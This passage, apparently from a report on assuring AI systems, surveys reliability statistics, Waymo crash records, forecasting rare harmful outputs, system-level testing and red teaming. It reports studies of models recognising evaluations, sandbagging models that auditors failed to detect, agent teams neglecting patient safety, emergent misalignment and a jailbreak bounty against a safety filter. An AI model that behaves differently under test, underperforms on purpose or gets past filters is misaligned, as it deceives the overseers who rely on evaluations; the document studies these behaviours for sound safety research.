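Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record implies about the future. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t₀* hours without failure should believe that it will last another *t* hours with probability:

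**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Assessors usually start with some opinion, because they know something about how the maker works. By similar reasoning, if a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%, which is useful evidence and suggests how much a good management system might add to test results. But an 8% chance of missing the target is very large when the target is one failure in a billion hours, and few makers could prove that even one earlier product had met it. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining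 a good process with a long clean test improves confidence, but not dramatically.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars have since provided a large real-world example. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. This would show only that the cars were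 no worse than people. To show that they were 20% better would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), because the two rates are so close. (That paper criticises the estimate for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.)

Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, and considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim. But the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

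By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply roughly these numbers:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
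| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, even with a count as small as three. The 95% interval extends up to about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, checked part of this record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. It found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders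 can't calculate their crash rates. The study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, limits the findings to the driverless vehicles studied.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injuries than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would not quite be enough to show that the cars are no worse. The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but that is an inference from the injury data.

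The record is also weak evidence of safety on other roads and in other weather. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its cities get almost no snow. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The company says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have appeared in the crash statistics.

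In the same article, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also pointed out that Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

Most of these miles also came after Waymo began carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the original decision to release the cars. Waymo says it decides whether a version is safe enough by other means, including a "safety case" (a structured argument with supporting evidence), and uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

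### Predicting failures that testers have not seen

Testers can learn more from a clean test if they measure how close the system came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses once might produce a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability". They measured it by running the same prompt many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful answer.

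Much of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts. The researchers therefore took the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and used them to predict the highest in a much larger set. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, which suggests a pattern of this form:

**−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)**

Here only one prompt in *n* has an elicitation probability of p(n) or higher, and *c* and *k* are constants estimated from the test.

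Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, to 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

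Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

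The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those that might make a model act as a medical or sales assistant, and predicted whether any would lead it to choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. Their predictions were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not show how it would act on a real task.

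These results are promising for a developer who wants an early warning, but would be weak grounds for a certificate. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while going from 1,000 tests to ten million daily uses requires a factor of 10,000. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. And a tester has to name a behaviour before measuring how likely it is.

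### Types of failure that nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how often new types of failure will appear without knowing what those types are. Suppose they run 2,000 sessions with an AI agent and sort the failures into types, with at most one type per session. Some types occur repeatedly, but 12 occur only once.

Now imagine shuffling the sessions into a random order and looking at the last one. It shows a new type only if its failure appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 sessions. Each session is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. The chance that session 2,001 will show a new type is almost the same:

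**chance of a new type on the next trial ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of trials**

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. The same result follows algebraically. If type *i* occurs with probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in *n* trials is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that a trial produces a type not seen in the previous *n* − 1 trials.

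At ten million sessions a day, 0.6% would mean about 60,000 sessions a day with failures of types that the testers had never seen. These failures could all be of one type, or there could be a few each of thousands of types, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful they would be. If no type occurred exactly once in testing, the estimate would be zero, but new types could still appear, for the same reason that a clean record does not prove a failure rate of zero.

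The estimate also depends on how assessors sort the failures. An assessor who groups all wrong medical advice together will find fewer failure types that occur only once than an assessor who separates wrong doses from missed drug interactions. The two could report quite different estimates from the same 2,000 sessions, so they should publish their categories too.

Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, brought this approach to his field in *STADS* (2018). He treated the behaviours of a program as species and automatically generated test inputs as samples from the wild. A tester can then estimate how likely the next input is to reveal something new, and decide whether further testing is worthwhile. Böhme and his colleagues later found that the standard estimate is too low for tools that use earlier discoveries to choose their next inputs. Red teamers work in the same way, so assessors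 should not apply the formula directly to their results. (A later section covers how testers search for new failures.)

### When the assumptions fail

The zero-failure limit and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use.

Test questions are often less independent than they look. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 20 questions, each worded in 50 slightly different ways, and the system always gets either every wording of a question right or every wording wrong. The test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit is 14% instead of 0.3%. Failures in use can also come in groups, because every copy of a system has the same weaknesses. Three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure, and a prompt that defeats one copy of a chatbot will probably work on the others.

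Updates break the second assumption. In Paul and Nandy's study, a clean record from before the company rebuilt the document collection would have been poor evidence about how the financial advice chatbot behaved afterwards. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to be highly confident that it has not is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Discarding all earlier evidence after every small change would be excessive, but there is no agreed method for deciding how much to keep. Developers can also produce a clean record by fixing each failure and repeating the same tests until the system passes them all. The formula does not apply to that record, because the developers adjusted the system to those tests.

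Tests may differ from real use because users ask different things, work in different conditions or deliberately look for weaknesses. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in nearly all cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's newest model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend). Anthropic also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models did, and acknowledged that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

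If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the trials in which it suspects one put no upper limit on its failure rate in use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 count, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the results set no upper limit.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Testers can check this by comparing its behaviour in trials where it mentions being tested with its behaviour in trials where it does not, though it may suspect a test without saying so. Testers can also use tests built from real users' sessions, which should be harder to recognise. However, ordinary sessions contain few of the dangerous situations that testers most need to examine, and adding them may make the model suspicious again.

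## What is missed when the model is tested without the system around it?

Tests built from real sessions resemble real use more closely, but they still leave out the people, equipment and other software around the model. These made a large difference when Google first tried its diabetic eye disease software in Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics. The software had matched specialists in earlier tests, but many nurses had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms they could not darken, and the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections delayed results, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because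 a referral could mean a long journey.

A test on clear images doesn't measure what happens to patients whose images the software rejects. If the software finds 95% of severe cases in the images it accepts, and accepts 79% of images, it finds about 75% of severe cases at the first appointment (assuming rejected images are no more likely to show disease than accepted ones). Whether the other patients get a diagnosis depends largely on whether they can travel to a second appointment. It was right for the software to reject images it could not grade reliably. The problem came from using software with this safeguard in dimly lit rooms far from hospitals.

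### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor of a leading AI company can draw a false conclusion about the whole from an accurate finding about one part.

An auditor may examine only the most tightly controlled product. AI companies run many versions of their models at once, including versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled, while an internal coding agent based on the same model is free to alter the company's servers.

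The product can also change after the audit. The company that sells it might keep the same model but relax a filter, add a tool or send some users' questions to a cheaper model. Sometimes an outside supplier makes the change, such as replacing the language model that a hospital's triage software relies on overnight. The 44th requirement in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* concerns this kind of dependency. To meet it, an auditor would probably need a list of outside components with their versions, and a promise from each supplier to announce changes.

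Testing a model alone may understate the risk, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses to write a program for stealing passwords may still write each piece of it if another program splits the task into innocent-looking requests. Such testing may also overstate the risk, because strong controls can make a model with dangerous abilities fairly safe to use.

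Finally, a company's product can be secure while its internal systems are not. The company might protect its public service with logins and monitoring but store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public product's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen intellectual property related to AI research from at least two leading companies.

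Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the most important level of analysis. That makes sense for an insurer or a government concerned with everything a company does. But a hospital needs to know how its own version of a tool works with its own staff and records, and it would learn little about that from an audit of the developer's data centres.

### Safety belongs to the system

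The argument for testing whole systems is older than modern AI. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a system, not of its parts. Inspecting one valve can't show whether a nuclear plant is safe, because the valve's effect depends on the rest of the plant.

Parts that each work as designed can also cause an accident together. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the software registered a brief signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs' signal would affect the software.

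Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), therefore looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback as well as broken parts. It has four main steps, and a fifth can turn the result into a test. For an AI tool that ranks patients in an emergency department, an invented example might run as follows:

1. **Name the loss and the hazard.** The loss is a death from a treatable condition. The hazard is that an urgent patient waits too long.
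2. **Map who controls what.** The tool scores each patient on arrival, a nurse accepts or changes the score, and doctors see patients in that order. The nurse gets information from the screen and from looking at the patients.
3. **Ask how each action could be unsafe.** Someone might fail to take it, take it when they should not, take it too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Here, the nurse might fail to raise the priority of a patient who gets worse while waiting.
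4. **Find out why that might happen.** The tool calculates each score only once, but the screen does not show when. The nurse assumes that the tool is still monitoring the patient.
5. **Write a requirement and test it.** The screen must show the age of each score, and the tool must recalculate it every 30 minutes. Assessors then watch staff deal with a simulated patient who deteriorates after arrival.

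An accuracy test would miss this hazard because the score was correct when the tool calculated it. STPA might also miss it if the analyst left the screen out of the map, and the method does not estimate how often the hazard would occur.

### When the parts are AI agents

With teams of agents, researchers can run experiments that compare one part of a system with the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All nine ran on the same model as the single agent.

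One task was to build a classifier that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a classifier that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not achieve both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A budget of $1,000 per patient would pay for treating only 14 patients, so the classifier would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

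The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' classifiers detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five and one for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor could not have predicted these results from tests of single agents, or the result of one team task from the other.

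Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Coders often kept to their own module, so sometimes nobody ran the finished classifier on real data. The gap averaged 24 points across all the models, but fell to four after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the classifier, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

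That analysis is suggestive, but it relied on another language model to judge the agents' behaviour from transcripts, and that model knew each run's final result. It had to support its judgements with quotations, but knowing the result could still have influenced them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole product's safety, with permission to change any file, and have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. Human organisations often do the same. Auditors therefore also need to test how responsibility is divided among the agents.

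Agents that serve different people face another problem, because nobody has given them a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving everyone (a "coordinator") with teams in which each person had their own agent. The study used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send each other messages:

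| Setting | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

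The failures had different causes. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid without having read it. When software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. The model was the same each time, so testing it alone could not have measured the software's benefit.

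Better instructions also raised the clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, so separate agents do not necessarily do worse. The scenarios were artificial, and language models helped write them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real bookings will go wrong.

Harm can also arise among agents that never form a team. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 GPT agents choosing between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. An assessor testing one agent might well have considered its choice sensible, because the delay came from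 many agents making the same choice. Agents from two other model families moved in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

### Testing applications and the people who use them

Two government-backed programmes have tried to test more than the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one of them, ARIA, whose pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe three levels of testing. In model testing, every application receives a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal that suits their diet.

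Annotators then read the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined their answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
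| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. Scores for a single application sometimes differ considerably between levels. The TV guide did best in model testing and worst in ordinary use, while the meal planner did the reverse. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three level scores, so a good result at one level cannot cancel out a bad one at another.

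The numbers are still rough because model testing used only three to eight prompts per task, and NIST is still working on how to report the uncertainty in its scores. Field testers were following instructions in an experiment, so they had less at stake than someone with a real food allergy. NIST says in its *ARIA Program Overview* that it did not design ARIA for oversight or certification. The programme has continued, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

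Red teaming could also cover the wider system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teams mostly look for flaws in models. They want teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, including banks and hospitals, with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules required an outside firm to test an application that was live or about to be, not just the underlying model. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the firms rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful, except when checking for offensive or dangerous content in public-facing products. They mostly had to create new test cases for each application.

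The foundation also recommends checking intermediate steps, which it considers necessary for agents. For example, a hospital assistant might retrieve a patient's records, summarise them and then suggest a treatment. If it retrieved the wrong patient's records but happened to suggest a correct treatment, a tester who saw only the final answer would not notice the error.

The pilot tested applications but deliberately excluded "process compliance", so it did not audit the organisations around them. Its purpose was to collect good practice. It did not compare tested applications with untested ones, so its results cannot show how many failures the testing prevented.

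### Asking everyone involved

Kim and colleagues approached the problem through the organisation, using an interview protocol with questions for six groups: leaders, designers, developers, the staff who put the system into service, its users, and the people it affects. The questions cover the system from the decision to build it through to monitoring in use.

Assessors then fill in a "maturity matrix", grading both the process and the outcome for each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One topic, for example, is whether a system suits an organisation's way of working. A team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how staff do the job today, and the lowest outcome grade if the old way of working is better on every relevant measure. The assessors combine the grades into one of four overall ratings, the lowest of which means that they did not get enough access to judge.

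The researchers tried this on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people for the first and seven for the second. At the company, business leaders had pushed for an AI project with little evidence that it was feasible, and nobody had adequately consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool's recommendations affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Testing either model alone would have missed these problems.

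There is little evidence that the method works. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so in practice they tested only the interviews, and arguably did not have enough access for a rating on their own scale. They tested the matrix on the same document tool they had used to develop it, and the tool's failure was already known because the company had abandoned it. They did not interview anyone affected by the housing decisions. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but they judged only a ten-minute presentation, and one could not imagine any of their past employers agreeing to such an assessment.

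Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their results exploratory. A stronger trial would have separate teams assess the same systems, then check whether the teams found the same problems and whether fixing them improved the results.

### Making one argument from many kinds of evidence

An assurance case uses an argument to combine evidence that doesn't add up to a single number, such as accuracy scores, interviews and observations of staff. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

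For the triage tool, the main claim might be that it does not make urgent patients at this hospital wait dangerously long. This could rest on four smaller claims:

- The scores are accurate for this hospital's patients.
- Staff notice and correct most of the wrong scores.
- The scores stay up to date while patients wait.
- Any change by a supplier leads to new tests.

The case must also explain why these four claims are enough.

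Engineers call a recorded objection a "defeater". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish three kinds in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). Suppose the evidence for the claim about staff is a day of observation. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as that nurses on night shifts rarely change a score. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that the nurses knew someone was watching. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound, such as that the observers came on a quiet day and never saw a full waiting room.

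Whoever writes the case puts each defeater, or doubt, beside the point it challenges, then either answers it with more evidence or leaves it open. Readers can then see which doubts remain, which an ordinary certificate does not show.

Small doubts can add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, even if the argument joining them is perfect. Assessors also have no natural point at which to stop looking for objections. In techUK's article *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the engineering firm Synoptix asks how assessors can know that more analysis would not uncover another serious risk. Synoptix favours assurance cases, and presumably sells help with them, but assessors cannot answer that question with an assurance case either.

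The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a review for the British government found the case full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Recording defeaters helps only if somebody has the time, knowledge and independence to raise them.

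### The UN's rules for automated driving

New UN rules on automated driving make a safety case part of the approval of a vehicle. A UN body adopted them on 24 June 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Audit.** The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers development, production and use, and auditors check it.
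- **Tests.** The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, it must also show that these methods are credible.
- **Safety case.** The manufacturer argues from this evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **In-service reports.** It monitors vehicles on the road and reports "critical and significant occurrences".

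Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in another. A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, but only as realistically as its designers programmed it. A test track uses real brakes and sensors but can reproduce only a few situations. Public roads produce situations that nobody planned, though rarely the most dangerous ones. Reports from cars in use can add incidents that crash statistics leave out, such as Waymo's cars entering a closed construction area without hitting anything, but only if regulators count such incidents as significant.

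The draft rules leave much to judgement. They rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the drafts do not set a single performance figure. An authority that doubts a manufacturer's case will therefore have to explain why the remaining risk is "unreasonable", much as an authority under the AI Act has to argue about what is "appropriate".

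There are two regulations because countries belong to two different vehicle treaties. This may be why ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives a start date of late July 2026, while the Straits Times page gives January 2027. A UN official told Xinhua in *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States have endorsed the rules. It is too early to know whether approvals under them will predict safety on the road. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the regulations a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

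### The price of breadth

Broader assessments depend more on judgement. Anyone can check the error count in a fixed test, but two assessors may disagree about whether a conversation was harmful or a team "mature". In ARIA, annotators had to decide whether an application had broken its rules. They reached that question 741 times and could not tell in 111 of them (15%). Some of Kim and colleagues' experts also expected assessors to reach different judgements. If the same system could pass with one assessor and fail with another, companies would have a reason to look for the more lenient one.

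Testing broadly also takes a lot of computation and time. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once, with one model and one arrangement of agents, used about 3.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Brundage and colleagues expect even a limited audit of one system to take weeks, and deeper audits, which a later section describes, to take months or years.

Testing every combination of parts is impossible for most systems. A system with 20 components has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and each group could interact in different ways. It is also unclear where a system ends. The triage tool's effects depend on the nurses, the number of beds and the hospital's budget, and perhaps on whether neighbouring hospitals use the same tool and send patients to the same place. Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, but even they leave out slow social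 changes such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

It is probably most practical to set the boundary according to the hazard. If the danger is that an urgent patient waits too long, assessors need to include everything that can affect the wait, and can leave out the developer's other products. STPA helps because it picks out a few interactions that are worth testing realistically. The triage example needs a simulated patient, a nurse and an afternoon, which is much less than an audit of the company would need. But the boundary then depends on which hazards the assessors have thought of, and one they missed may involve a part of the system that they left out.

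## Which methods find risks that nobody has listed?

A checklist can show whether a system has the listed problems, but not whether it has others. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial safety benchmark for chatbots that divides hazards into 13 categories. Its 43,090 test prompts cover only seven of them. A chatbot could pass every prompt and still be unsafe in the other six categories, or in a way that fits none of the 13. Later versions of a benchmark can add categories, but somebody has to think of them first. The AI Act's duty to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks has the same limit.

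### The unknown and hazardous area

Car engineers have a standard that makes the search for unlisted hazards an explicit goal. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when nothing in a car has broken but the design is inadequate. For example, a camera in perfect working order might not recognise a pedestrian who is carrying a mattress. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

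| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of area 3 as the original feature of this approach. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains how engineers shrink that area in two steps. Identifying a hazard moves it to area 2, and fixing the design then moves it to area 1.

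*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk. One undiscovered scenario that occurs on every wet evening could be more dangerous than a thousand that almost never happen. Manufacturers can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but for unknown ones they have to show statistically that the remaining risk is low enough, for instance by varying the features of a scenario systematically or at random. Before release, they must also plan how to monitor cars on the road for hazards they missed.

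Random variation can produce combinations that nobody had considered, but only from features that engineers chose to vary. A simulator that varies only pedestrians' speed and position will never put a mattress on the road. The Good–Turing estimate can suggest that new types of failure remain, but it doesn't identify them.

### Unknown to whom?

Some risks are unknown only to the assessor. The developer may have seen a failure in its own tests and not mentioned it, or another company may have published a report about the same problem. Better disclosure can bring these risks to the assessor's attention without new research.

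Other risks are unknown to the developer but familiar to somebody else, such as a nurse, a fraud investigator or a speaker of a language the developer did not test. Assessors can find these by involving more people. Nobody knows about the remaining risks, so assessors can find them only by experimenting and noticing unexpected results. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which surprised the researchers.

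### Brainstorming and red teaming by people

Impact assessments, STPA and other structured brainstorming methods work best for risks that a participant could recognise if asked the right question.

A Swiss government laboratory invited a small American drug company to speak at a conference about how its technology might be misused. The company designed drug molecules with AI software trained to avoid toxic ones. Its researchers, Urbina and colleagues, wrote in 2022 that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation. As an experiment, they made the software reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Experts on chemical weapons would have imagined this danger more easily than the company did.

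People who brainstorm risks from an old description of a system can easily miss what has changed, as happened with the risk register for Paul and Nandy's financial advice chatbot.

Red teamers interact with the system itself, so they can find problems they would not have imagined. In 2024, a tester was talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o when the model shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI reported this in its safety documentation and added a safeguard. A list of hazards written for text chatbots would probably not have included unprompted voice imitation.

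Skilled people also miss problems, especially when someone has hidden them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of experts tried to pick out models that another team had trained to underperform on tests. The experts could not do this reliably by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Some harmless models looked suspicious because they had decoy habits, such as overusing double negatives.

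### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report problems, so it can reach people the developer would never have thought to hire. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding harms caused by its image-cropping program, which it had already tested for racial and gender bias. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the program favoured ones that looked younger and slimmer, as well as ones with lighter skin. Another entrant, Roya Pakzad, found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

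Most bounties specify what the sponsor will pay for. In 2024, Anthropic offered money for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting its model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype filter without finding one. When the company opened a later version to the public in February 2025, somebody found one within a week. The later version rejected fewer harmless questions, so the prototype may not have had the same weakness, but the first group's failure was a poor guide to what the public would find. Participants also had no financial reason to report other kinds of problems.

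### Automated auditing agents

Companies increasingly use one AI model to search for problems in another. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then generates the details and simulates the users and software tools, while the target model responds. The auditor can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores each conversation so people can read the most worrying ones.

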